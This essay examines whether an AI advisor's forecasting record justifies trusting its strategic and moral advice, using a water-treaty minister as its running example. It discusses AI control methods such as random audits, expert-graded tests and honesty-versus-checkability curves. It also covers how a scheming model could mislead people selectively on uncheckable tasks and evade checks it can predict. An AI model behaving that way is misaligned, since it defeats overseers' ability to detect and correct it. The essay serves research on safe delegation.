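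How long the minister defers also matters. Knutzen thinks it is much less troubling to form a moral belief on somebody's word than to still hold it for that reason alone twenty years later, and that deferring at the start makes sense only when the matter is urgent. A minister with a week left to sign might defer on (c). But if the government could still give its farmers no better reason than the advisor's word in 2045, it would have done something wrong, even if the advice was right.

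### Facts from the advisor, values from the client

An obvious way around this is to divide the work. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, John wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar but doesn't know which one does. He asks Stephanie, who works in the field, and donates accordingly. Nobody would find this suspicious, because he chose the goal himself and relied on her only for facts. In the same way, the advisor could forecast what each plan would do, and the minister could decide which results are better. The track record would then support everything the advisor contributed.

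This works for John because "most lives per dollar" tells Stephanie exactly what to look up. "How much hardship should people accept?" doesn't. Suppose the advisor compares rationing with no rationing, and its forecasts are perfectly accurate. (The numbers are invented, and a person-year is one person short of water for one year.)

| What the minister wants to minimise | With rationing | Without rationing |
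|---|---|---|
| Shortage up to 2045 | 1.0 million person-years | 0.2 million |
| Shortage up to 2100 | 1.0 million person-years | 3.2 million |
| The same, with later shortage discounted by 5% a year | 1.0 million person-years | 0.7 million |
| Farms lost up to 2100 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

Rationing is better in the second row and worse in the other three, although all four rows use the same forecasts. The first two rows differ only in the time horizon. If the advisor stopped at 2045 because the treaty ends then, it would have decided most of (c) without mentioning values.

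The third row counts harm for less the later it happens. If the earlier shortages occur around 2035 and the later ones around 2072, they are 37 years apart, so at 5% a year the later 3 million person-years count as 3/1.05^37, or about 0.5 million. Rationing avoids those at a cost of 0.8 million extra person-years before 2045. The two plans come out equal at the rate r where:

3/(1 + r)^37 = 0.8, so r ≈ 3.6%

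On this measure, rationing is preferable only for people who discount future shortages by less than about 3.6% a year. The advisor can calculate that threshold, but its forecasting record is no evidence about whether the minister's discount rate should be above or below it.

Choosing a measure of harm involves values too. Counting farms favours people who would lose everything over a larger number who would each lose a little. Even "person-years of shortage" isn't neutral, because a plan that drove families out of the valley would score well on it. People who live elsewhere, or who are never born, can't run short of the valley's water.

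The table may also leave out options, as the minister's three strategies left out a jointly owned dam. One missing option could be to ration water and charge city households to compensate the farmers. If the advisor never mentions this, the minister will struggle to weigh the farmers' interests against the grandchildren's, when it might be better to ask how much the cities should pay.

Tennant and colleagues note that a user's choice of which facts to present often reflects the user's values, and the same is presumably true of an advisor's choice. Their results on users' stated views also suggest that a minister who states a preference before asking for the facts may get a selection that suits it.

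Dividing the work is still worthwhile. The table shows the minister that the decision depends on the time horizon, the discount rate and how much a lost farm matters, which is far more useful than a bare recommendation. The advisor could also add rows that farmers, city households and the minister's opponents ask for, though somebody still has to decide when the table is complete.

### Predicting what the client would come to think

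The minister may not have a settled view about discount rates to supply. McGrath has suggested a kind of moral track record that could help. Suppose you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and more often than not you have come to accept the friend's view after further thought. You might then reasonably think the friend is probably right about whatever you disagree on now.

An advisor could build up a similar record by forecasting the minister's own views:

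1. The minister writes down a view on a moral question, such as whether cities should compensate farmers.
2. The advisor records the chance that the minister will change sides after three months of reading and argument. The minister doesn't see this forecast.
3. Somebody else chooses the reading and the people to argue with.
4. The minister gives a final view, and the staff score the forecast.

The third step matters because an advisor that chose the reading could improve its score by steering the minister towards the view it had predicted.

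The advisor should have to beat a simple rule, as with other forecasts. If the minister changes sides on 10 of 50 questions, an advisor that gave a 20% chance every time would get a Brier score of 0.16. Only a clearly lower score would show that the advisor could tell which views would change.

Such a score would measure how well the advisor knows the minister, including which arguments the minister finds convincing. Its value as evidence depends on what makes a moral view right. Constructivists think moral claims are true because they follow from a person's own practical commitments. On some versions of this view, two ministers with different commitments could have different right answers to (c). The score would then be fairly direct evidence, because knowing what the minister would conclude after enough careful thought would come close to knowing the right answer for that minister.

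Even then, an advisor that can predict what someone will conclude after three months of reflection may not be able to predict what they would conclude after ten years. The minister is also deciding for millions of other people. The advisor could repeat the exercise with farmers and city households, but not with people who will be born in 2080, because they don't exist yet.

On Korsgaard's version of constructivism, the commitments that matter are ones every agent must have, so the right answer is the same for everyone. McGrath points out that some people would then be better than others at working out that answer, which brings back the problem of identifying them.

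If moral realism is true, predicting what a client would endorse after reflection is useful only to the extent that the client's reflection leads towards the truth. An advisor might correctly predict that a slaveholder would still approve of slavery after years of thought. The advisor would score very well for accuracy, but acting on its prediction would be terribly wrong.

People also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with argument. McGrath thinks American opinion of same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s partly because popular public figures came out as gay. An advisor could have predicted that change by understanding celebrity, without having any view on whether it was an improvement. (Many people would say it was, but they would be using their own moral judgement to say so.)

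### Forecasting as a source of opinions

Alexander set aside the AI forecasters' low odds on his favoured treaty, but he still suggests that forecasting could become the "opinion layer" of AI. Companies mostly train their models to avoid taking sides on controversial questions, which disappoints him because those are the questions where better thinking might help most. But he worries that if AI systems do have opinions, those opinions will be those of the companies that make them, the governments that regulate them or whichever mob complains loudest. He proposes instead finding the method of reasoning that does best on forecasting benchmarks and using it on contested questions too.

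Judging AI advisors by their forecasting records is attractive because people who disagree about politics can still agree on who forecast best. This is a good way to judge them on contested questions of fact, such as whether a policy will cause a recession, subject to the earlier doubts about long-range forecasts. If a company made its model exaggerate the benefits of the company's favourite policies, the model would get a worse score once those forecasts could be checked.

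A factual record gives much less support to advice about values, and Alexander's own examples show why. If a user asked how to vote, his ideal AI would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss with the user which was better, rather than name a candidate. If a user asked about a marriage, it might give an 85% chance of divorce within five years. Someone who would gladly have those five years anyway could accept the forecast and still marry. This is the same division between facts and values as before, and it has the same weaknesses.

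Alexander also imagines two AI forecasters disagreeing about whether JD Vance would be a great president, and suggests that prediction markets could settle such disputes. But a market can't pay out on "great" until someone replaces it with something measurable, such as economic growth or approval ratings, and that choice is a large part of what voters disagree about.

A moral realist might hope for more than this, because good forecasters weigh evidence carefully and change their minds when they should, and both habits probably help with ethics. But an advisor with these habits could have any values. Two advisors could have identical scores and give the minister opposite advice on (c) because one cared equally about every generation and the other cared only about people now alive.

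McGrath mentions another possible link between forecasting and ethics. Many people think that societies that act immorally tend to suffer for it, for example through unrest. If so, unrest is some evidence of injustice, and an advisor that predicts unrest well can give the minister indirect evidence about which plans are unjust. That might work for the farmers, who can block roads if the government rations their water unfairly, but it won't work for people born in 2080, who can't protest against a treaty until long after it has expired.

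## Is this different from trusting a human expert?

These doubts about AI advisors may seem to rule out trusting human experts too. People take advice they can't check from doctors, lawyers and officials every day, partly because those experts have been right before. You can see whether a lawyer wins your case in court, but if you settle on the lawyer's advice, you never learn what the jury would have decided. Even so, few people think it foolish to take that advice.

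The water minister does the same. Suppose the ministry's senior diplomat wants to demand a fixed volume of water, while the AI advisor recommends a short interim deal and new reservoirs. Nobody has scored either one's advice on twenty-year treaties, and the specialists in Tetlock's early research did barely better than random guessing. A minister who trusts the diplomat but dismisses the AI because its strategic advice hasn't been scored seems to apply a double standard.

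This is the strongest reply to the sceptic, and it refutes the claim that reliance always requires a scored record on the same kind of question. But past success is only one of several reasons for trusting a human expert, and the others may not apply to an AI advisor. The comparison could also show that the minister trusts the diplomat too much.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert first. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought novices could do better than that by using five kinds of evidence:

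- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- whether other experts agree
- what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. They can notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of superior expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers may only show skill at debating. The warning applies much more strongly to AI advisors because they can answer any objection fluently in seconds. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant argued against people's answers to the questions they were least sure about. It persuaded them 82% of the time when its own answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference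 that could easily be due to chance.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but if novices can't judge answers in a field, it's unclear how they can score an expert's past answers. His solution is that a claim can be "esoteric" at one time, when only experts can judge it, and "exoteric" later, when novices can too. For example, in 2001 ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see.

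If somebody keeps making esoteric claims that turn out to be right, novices can infer that this person has knowledge and methods they lack. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there were many possible answers. Goldman's example is the engineers who first worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Almost any other series of steps would have failed.

We can then also give the expert credit on claims that laypeople still can't check. An astronomer who has been right about many eclipses deserves to be believed about the one in 2130, even though nobody deciding now whether to believe the prediction is likely to see it. Goldman thinks we can also give some credit to people whom a proven expert has trained or vouched for.

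The advisor's thousand forecasts fit this account well, because they were esoteric when the advisor made them and exoteric a few weeks or months later. They are therefore good evidence that the advisor has some expertise. But eclipses are an unusually favourable case, because astronomers use the same laws of motion to predict next year's eclipse as one in 2130. For question (b), the choice of treaty strategy, the minister doesn't know whether methods that work over weeks or months also work over longer periods. Claims about the strategies not chosen will also never become exoteric.

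Goldman's inference from proven experts to their trainees depends on the quality of the training. A junior hydrologist works for years under someone who corrects mistakes and can fail a weak student. An AI model might seem to deserve credit as a trainee because it has learned from experts' writings, but a model that has only read the senior hydrologist's papers has had no such supervision. A developer could hire hydrologists to provide it.

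Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Novices have some good evidence about experts, but often not enough to settle a disagreement between them.

### What a human record comes with

Someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does well on others, so we can infer quite a lot about what else a person can do from a few successes. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition suggest that this inference has limits even for people.

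An AI's abilities may correlate differently from a human's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on some tasks and poorly on others that seemed similar. They called the boundary between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier". On tasks beyond this frontier, management consultants with access to GPT-4 could do worse than those without it. GPT-4 is now very old and today's models can do far more, but their abilities could still be uneven. Developers can try to make them more even by training on a wider range of tasks. Until somebody measures how an AI advisor's abilities correlate, the minister shouldn't assume that they correlate as a human's do.

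We also know roughly what other people want. The diplomat may hope for a promotion or a quiet life, and the minister can allow for that. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who knows who paid for a study can better judge how sceptical to be of its conclusions.

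The minister can find out who made and sold the AI advisor, but its own aims, if it has any, are much harder to guess than a diplomat's. The participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments weren't good at this kind of judgement. They talked with an assistant that had been instructed to mislead them and kept arguing for wrong answers. After seeing the right answers, they rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on average.

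A human expert usually has a career to lose. An AI model has nothing quite like one, and its developer may replace it within months. The developer's long-term reputation gives the company a reason to build honest advisors, but it doesn't give the advisor itself a reason to be honest. The diplomat's career is also weaker protection than it looks, since the diplomat may well have retired by 2045. The diplomat is careful now mostly because of the opinion of colleagues who can recognise shoddy work.

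Professional sanctions work in a similar way, and they may be the most important difference between human experts and AI advisors. A tribunal disciplining a lawyer can ask whether the lawyer read the documents, disclosed any conflict of interest and did what a competent colleague would have done, all without knowing what a jury would have decided. A profession can therefore police advice even when nobody can check the results.

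AI advisors have faced little of this accountability. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what organisations that use AI can learn from staff vetting, Martin and Mercer (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable, and that there was no agreement on who else should answer for it. But governments could create something similar. Withdrawing a bad model would remove every copy at once, whereas a tribunal cannot remove a whole school of bad lawyers at once. Fines and bans could deter the company, even if nothing can deter the model. The difficult part would be deciding what counts as competent work for an AI advisor.

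### When is a second opinion worth having?

Patients can ask another doctor, and the minister could ask another AI advisor. How much this helps depends on whether the second opinion is independent of the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Agreement from a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, even if the guru is usually right.

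He shows this with Bayes's theorem. Let H be a claim, and suppose that adviser X and then adviser Y both say it is true. Their agreement multiplies the odds in favour of H by:

[P(X says H, if H is true) / P(X says H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

A blind follower always agrees, so the second fraction is 1 and Y's opinion changes nothing. The fraction is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

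Suppose two advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the minister thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely before hearing from them.

| Second adviser | Both wrong on the same question | Chance that "yes" is right if both say it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 4% of the time | 94% |
| Shares many of its mistakes | 12% | 86% |
| Copies it | 20% | 80% |

Human experts are often less independent than they look. Goldman notes that people in the same field commonly learn from the same person. Two diplomats who trained at the same academy may both favour the theory of negotiation taught there. But human experts still have different careers, employers and experiences, which copies of an AI model don't.

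Martin and Mercer recommend having models from several vendors check one another. That seems sensible, but the minister should first find out how often the models are wrong together on questions with known answers. Even then, they might share more mistakes about treaties than about elections.

### Vetting an advisor like an official

Governments have long had to trust officials whose conduct they can't fully observe. Personnel security is the practice of reducing the risk such people pose. Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and think the definition fits AI systems too.

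Some researchers use a model of trustworthiness with four parts: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over fairly well from people to AI, but are less sure that benign intentions do. A record of a thousand forecasts is mainly evidence about competence and consistency. That isn't enough to justify trusting a person either, since a sensible government wouldn't give officials access to secrets merely because they are good at their jobs.

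Some security measures come before an organisation decides to trust someone. For a human applicant these include checking identity, work history, criminal records and large debts. Martin and Mercer suggest rough equivalents for AI:

- A model card, the document describing a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV.
- The place where a developer designed and trained the system is a little like nationality.
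- An organisation such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems.

The CV comparison also fits because developers usually write their own model cards, just as applicants write their own CVs. A careful user would look for evaluations by people other than the developer, as a careful employer calls an applicant's referees.

The organisation also keeps monitoring people after it has granted them trust, using software that flags unusual behaviour and confidential channels for colleagues to report concerns. This matters because most known insider threats were people who turned harmful only after they joined. An AI system can change too, through new training data, a well-meant edit to its instructions or malicious text from an outsider. The minister therefore needs to know whether the advisor is still the system that made the thousand forecasts.

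This model is useful because it doesn't rely on past success alone. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI system with a mostly accurate history might get away with one very damaging lie. But much of personnel security aims to catch acts such as theft, sabotage and leaking, which often leave traces in access logs, while a slightly slanted treaty memo does not. Limiting the advisor's access to files would also do little to stop it giving bad advice. And Martin and Mercer admit that many established practices have little empirical evidence behind them even for people, so the minister would have a sensible checklist but not a proven defence.

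### How people extend trust to AI

People already draw inferences from an AI system's record all the time, whether or not they should. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

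For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's estimate for the second. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. In a statistical model that Vafa and colleagues fitted to the data, the average chance of a changed estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted expectations with the answers of eight language models. When they gave equal weight to trusting wrong answers and doubting right ones, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When they penalised misplaced trust very heavily, as a user who needed to be 99% sure might, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the best model scored 0.392. That gap is small and all eight models are long out of date, so these results don't show how today's models would rank.

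Their explanation of how a better model can lead to worse results is still useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and people correctly use it only for that. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. Users who see it do well on multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. They would then get more wrong answers than users of the first model, even though the second model can do more.

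*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports evidence from Dreyfuss and Raux that people mistakenly judge what a language model can do by what humans find difficult. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether trust moves from one task to the next. They had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant to spot grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer.

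People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This may be partly because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. But when the analysis left out people's earlier estimates, the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted their starting estimates on the next, so experience probably mattered too.

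Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between these tasks as irrational. That is too strict, because one system was apparently doing all three, and its success at one could reasonably count for something on the others. But the minister would have no correct answers with which to adjust that initial confidence. Participants could correct their first impression in each new task, though they moved only about half as far as Bayes's theorem required. If the minister is like these participants, and the forecasts raise the minister's confidence in the advisor by 30 points, confidence in its strategic advice would start 9 to 12 points higher.

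Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones directly. In their fourth experiment, some participants discussed five questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 and others with a fellow participant. The advisers argued for answers that the experimenters had assigned, and the person taking advice saw the correct answer after each conversation. Over all the conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. In the last conversation, when the adviser always disagreed with them, the adviser's record made a large difference for AI and little or none for people:

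| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded by AI | Persuaded by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

The human advisers were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust doctors or diplomats. These advisers often argued for answers they didn't understand, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. A good record may have helped them less because their explanations were unconvincing even when their answers were right.

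More worryingly, in the first conversation, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers mostly starts high and falls when people see mistakes, rather than growing as the advisers prove themselves. The minister won't see the AI's mistakes on question (b) in time to trust it less.

People were more discriminating in a small study, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), in which 20 students used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five tasks and trusted it more for some than for others. Average trust was lowest, at 3.10, for drafting an email, the task where the students most wanted to approve what the agent did. It was highest, at 3.95, when the agent only made a recommendation, because the students could accept or reject it. Being free to reject a recommendation is a good reason to worry less about it if you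 are able to judge it. The minister will also be free to reject the advisor's treaty strategy, but that freedom may not help the minister tell whether to do so.

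## What tests and limits would make reliance reasonable?

The minister can reject a treaty strategy, but that freedom would be more useful if a test could show when to reject one. A useful test is one that a trustworthy advisor would probably pass and an untrustworthy one would probably fail. More grain-price forecasts won't help, because an advisor that is reliable only on checkable questions would get them right too.

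Many proposed tests come from AI safety researchers who would like AI systems to take over research that people can't easily check. Greenblatt discusses a long list of them in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He assumes that somebody has dealt separately with scheming and anything else that would make a system behave very differently when tested. The minister can't assume that, so passing the tests is better evidence about a system's competence, effort and candour than about whether it has hidden aims.

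### Questions only an expert can grade

Suppose the minister's staff use the advisor to answer questions about string theory, a branch of physics they know nothing about. They can question the advisor for as long as they like before writing down an answer, which physicists then grade. The staff can't judge the advisor's claims any better than they can on question (b), the choice of treaty strategy, but the physicists can tell whether it misled them.

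The staff could compare the advisor's accuracy on string theory with its accuracy on equally difficult questions that they can check themselves. This could expose an advisor that works carefully only when its client might spot a mistake. With 100 questions of each kind and accuracy of around 90%, a gap of less than about 8 percentage points could easily be chance. Matching the difficulty would also be hard, since Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty are a poor guide to what models find hard.

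The staff could also use this set-up to test aids for checking answers, such as a second model that criticises the first. If they still can't tell good physics from bad with an aid's help, they shouldn't count on that aid for the treaty. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks it would be hard to get average crowdworkers to evaluate new string theory research this way.

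Passing the test would be evidence that the advisor doesn't exploit its client's ignorance. But the advisor might still exploit ignorance that everyone shares, since nobody knows as much about the results of twenty-year treaties as physicists know about string theory.

### Answers the advisor can't have read

A test is not useful if the advisor has already read the answer, so the staff need questions whose answers were published after its training data ends or were never made public. Recent research is the simplest source. The developer can also deliberately withhold material from training. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, suggests leaving out a year of safety research and then asking the model to rediscover the results.

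A one-year gap is of little use for testing advice about a twenty-year treaty. Greenblatt suggests developers could train a model from scratch on data with a very early cutoff. If the data ended in 2005, researchers could ask the model which strategy a government should have chosen in a negotiation that year, and historians could compare its answer with what happened over the next twenty years. But they would have direct evidence only about the strategy the government chose. A model trained on so much less data would probably also be weaker than the minister's advisor, so its results would mainly be evidence about the training method.

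A right answer is also weaker evidence of reliability if it may have leaked into the training data. In an earlier example, one right answer to an old question with three options raised the probability that the advisor is generally reliable from 0.78 to 0.91. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the answer was in the training data, in which case any advisor would get it right. A guesser would then be right 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 53% of the time instead of 33%, and the same right answer would raise the probability of reliability only to 0.86.

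Unpublished work is less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. Greenblatt points out that MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group, have unpublished research that may resemble the hardest-to-check work people would want from AI. Researchers could test whether a model reproduces those findings or improves on them. The water ministry has similar material in its confidential files, such as its negotiators' private views on why earlier talks failed. But these are only the negotiators' opinions, so an advisor graded against them might lose marks for understanding the failure better than they did, and would gain marks for repeating their mistakes.

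### Waiting for the result

The staff could file the advisor's strategic advice and score it as the results come in, some of them before 2045. For example, if the advisor thinks demanding a fixed volume will push the neighbour to build a dam, it can also estimate the chance that surveyors will start work within a year. If every memo included predictions like this, the staff would soon learn something about how well the advisor understands the neighbour, though not whether its conclusion about 2045 is right.

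The final result is a noisy test of advice, because good strategies sometimes fail. Suppose good advice leads to a secure water supply 70% of the time and useless advice 50% of the time. The staff would need about 36 treaties, on average, to shift the odds that the advisor is good rather than useless by a factor of 20. The developer would have replaced the advisor many times by then.

AI research is an easier case in this respect than the minister's, which depends on a river that can't be sped up. Greenblatt notes that developers could run a test project lasting a fifth as long as the work they eventually want to delegate. If the system works 50 times as fast as a person, the test might cover several years' worth of human work, and developers would have to extrapolate only by a factor of five.

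Greenblatt thinks evaluation is a bigger difficulty than length. On messy conceptual tasks, where checking the work isn't much easier than doing it, people might need years to evaluate what the system produced in its test.

### Checks the advisor can't predict

Checking every answer costs too much, but an advisor that can't tell which answers the staff will check may have a reason to be careful with all of them. Suppose that cheating on an answer, for example by hiding a gap in the analysis, gains the advisor g if nobody finds out. If the staff do find out, it gains nothing and pays a penalty P. If c is the chance that they check the answer, cheating is worth on average:

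(1 − c) × g − c × P

The expected payoff from cheating is negative only if the penalty P is more than g × (1 − c)/c, where g is the gain from cheating and c is the chance of getting caught. If the staff check 5% of answers and catch all the cheating in them, the penalty must exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the gain. If they catch only half of it, the chance of getting caught falls to 2.5% and the penalty must exceed 39 times the gain.

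A human advisor might be penalised by dismissal, but the obvious place to penalise an AI model is in training, where a very low score makes the behaviour less likely in future. Greenblatt suggests punishing cheating heavily in training when developers expect to catch it only occasionally. This could work even on a model with no long-term aims, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores best on average. After training, the threat of replacement would deter a model only if it had some aim that replacement would frustrate.

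Unpredictable checks fail when the advisor can tell that an answer can't be checked, as it plainly can with (b). The chance of a check, c, is then 0, so no penalty is large enough to deter it. If the staff check 5% of all answers but half of the questions are obviously uncheckable, the advisor faces no chance of a check on that half and a 10% chance on the other.

The staff can still check parts of an answer. Suppose a memo on (b) makes 200 factual claims, ten of them false. Staff who check 20 at random have a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. The minister should therefore insist on memos full of specific, sourced claims. But a memo could contain 200 true claims and still mislead the minister by leaving out the jointly owned dam.

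### Did the developer train it to forecast?

A forecasting record can test how an advisor handles unfamiliar work if its developer never trained it to forecast. In one of Greenblatt's more speculative ideas, developers leave out that training, then give the system huge resources and ask it to forecast as well as it can. The system would have to find its own method. It might train a copy of itself on past questions, for example, and then have to decide how much weight to give the copy's answers.

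A good score would be some evidence that the system handles new kinds of problem sensibly, which (b) also requires. But if the developer had trained the system on thousands of old forecasting questions, the same score might show only that the training worked. Two advisors with identical records could therefore deserve different amounts of trust on (b), so the minister should ask the developer whether it trained this system on such questions.

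### Plotting behaviour against the difficulty of checking

Greenblatt's most ambitious proposal is to measure how a model's behaviour changes as its work gets harder to check. It could go like this:

1. Train several copies of a model with graders of different quality. One copy's graders might have an hour for each memo and another's ten hours.
2. Have much better graders, with much more time, score each copy on new tasks that range from easy to very hard to check.
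3. For each copy, plot how well it behaves against how hard the task is to check.
4. Use the curves to estimate how the model would behave on tasks that nobody can check.

He would ideally like a "scaling law style graph" that also covers the length of the tasks. (Scaling laws are the fairly regular curves on which AI models improve as developers use more data and computing power.)

Suppose a developer is choosing between two training methods, A and B. During training, its graders have one hour for each memo. Afterwards, experts with plenty of time measure how often each model's memos admit every gap the model knew about. The numbers are invented.

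| Time an expert needs to check the memo | Method A: memos that admit every known gap | Method B: memos that admit every known gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| 10 hours | 95% | 85% |
| 100 hours | 94% | 65% |

A developer that looked only at the one-hour memos would choose B, which seems to have taught the model to admit the gaps that its graders would find. With A, honesty falls by only one point each time checking takes ten times as long. If that trend continued, honesty would be 93% for memos that take 1,000 hours to check.

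This experiment suits the minister's problem better than a longer track record would, because the minister needs to know how quickly the advisor's behaviour gets worse as checking gets harder. A track record shows its behaviour at only one level of difficulty.

The last step is the weak one. The curve might bend after 100 hours, and (b) differs from a memo that takes 1,000 hours to check, because no amount of work could settle it before the minister has to sign. The best graders also have blind spots. If every expert overrates fixed-volume treaties, a model that has learned this bias will score well at every point on the graph.

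Greenblatt has a partial answer to the second problem. Developers can train a model with weak graders, then check how much lower good graders rate it. The gap would show how readily the training method teaches a model its graders' mistakes, and a large gap would suggest that a model could also learn the mistakes that even the best graders make. He doesn't expect the results to form clean curves, though, and thinks developers will have to rely partly on their best guess. He thinks it would probably be "a huge mess" if they had only a few months for all this testing.

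Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives a simpler version with three levels of physics problems, of which people can check only the first two. If a model trained on level 1 also does well on level 2, that is some reason to expect it to do well on level 3. But this inference fails if the model knows which levels people can check and deliberately misleads them on the rest. Such a scheming model could show no drop in accuracy on any level that people can measure. Carlsmith thinks that if people can detect and prevent scheming, studying behaviour could be extremely powerful, even if they can see little of what happens inside the model.

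### Checking an answer or checking its source

Besides process-focused verification, which judges an answer by what produced it, Carlsmith describes output-focused verification, which examines the answer itself.

In a few cases, you can check an answer so directly that its source hardly matters. If someone gives you two numbers and says they multiply to make a third, you can do the multiplication yourself, whether the numbers came from a child or a superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that the usual tests of a solar cell, by contrast, may be reliable only when an ordinary company built it. A vastly more intelligent builder might be able to make a cell that passes them all and still doesn't work as intended.

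A forecast can't be checked until the event happens, so all trust in forecasts is process-focused. Even on question (a), whether the neighbouring government will fall by June, the minister has to rely until then on what is known about the advisor, including its track record.

Other evidence about the process can help. Carlsmith mentions reading a model's reasoning to see whether it is really trying to do the task, and ruling out specific problems such as manipulation or collusion with other AI systems. An outside auditor can also help, if it is independent of the party it audits.

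Carlsmith's broader hope is to build outward from what people can already verify, which he calls "epistemic bootstrapping". The ministry might do it like this:

1. Hydrologists test the advisor's model of the river against a century of flow records.
2. The staff use the model to check what the advisor says about reservoirs.
3. They use the claims that survive to compare how the three treaty strategies would cope with a long drought.

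Each step lets the ministry rely on something it couldn't have checked directly at the start. But errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all ten are sound is about 60%.

### A rule for following advice

These tests can change the probability that the advice is good, but the minister still has to decide whether that probability is high enough. Call it p. Let B be the gain from following good advice and L the loss from following bad advice, both compared with what the ministry would do without the advisor. Following the advice is then worth on average:

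p × B − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(B + L).

| Loss if the advice is bad | Follow it if the chance that it is good exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same as the gain if it is good | 50% |
| Twice the gain | 67% |
| 9 times the gain | 90% |
| 99 times the gain | 99% |

Suppose the advice on (b) has a 0.78 probability of being good, the figure that the advisor's record supported for general reliability. The minister should then follow the advice if the possible loss is less than about 3.5 times the possible gain. That includes the case where the loss and gain are equal, but not one where the loss would be nine times the gain.

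The 0.78 came partly from invented starting probabilities, and a more suspicious minister ended up with 0.50. That minister should follow the advice only if the loss would be smaller than the gain. The two ministers would therefore disagree whenever the loss is between 1 and 3.5 times the gain.

Reducing the loss from bad advice may be easier than making the advisor more likely to be right. Suppose the loss from a bad twenty-year treaty would be nine times the gain from a good one, but a clause letting either country reopen the treaty after five years would cut the loss to twice the gain. The chance of being right needed to justify relying on the advisor would fall from 90% to 67%, so an advisor with a 78% chance would qualify. Starting with small stakes also limits the loss, though a patient, hostile advisor would behave well until the stakes grew.

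Another option is to test the advisor further before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test first in between.

A minister with a p of 0.78 and a possible loss of 9B could be in the middle range. To keep the sums simple, suppose a generally reliable advisor would give good advice on the treaty and a selectively reliable one would give bad advice. Without more tests, the minister should ignore the advice and gain nothing. The minister could instead ask three old strategic questions, each with three options, and follow the advice only if the advisor gets all three right. A generally reliable advisor would do so 86% of the time and a guesser 4% of the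 time, so this plan is worth on average:

0.78 × 0.86 × B − 0.22 × 0.04 × 9B ≈ 0.6B

It would therefore be worth spending up to about 0.6B to find three suitable questions that the advisor has never seen.

### How far should people delegate?

The most cautious policy is to confine AI advice to matters that people can check. The minister would ask about the neighbouring government but not about the treaty strategy. This wouldn't require developers to solve alignment in full, because people would usually discover bad advice soon enough to correct it. The advisor would still need to be honest when checks are rare. The policy is also less restrictive than it may seem, since people could ask an AI system to teach them how a new technology works instead of just asking for a design.

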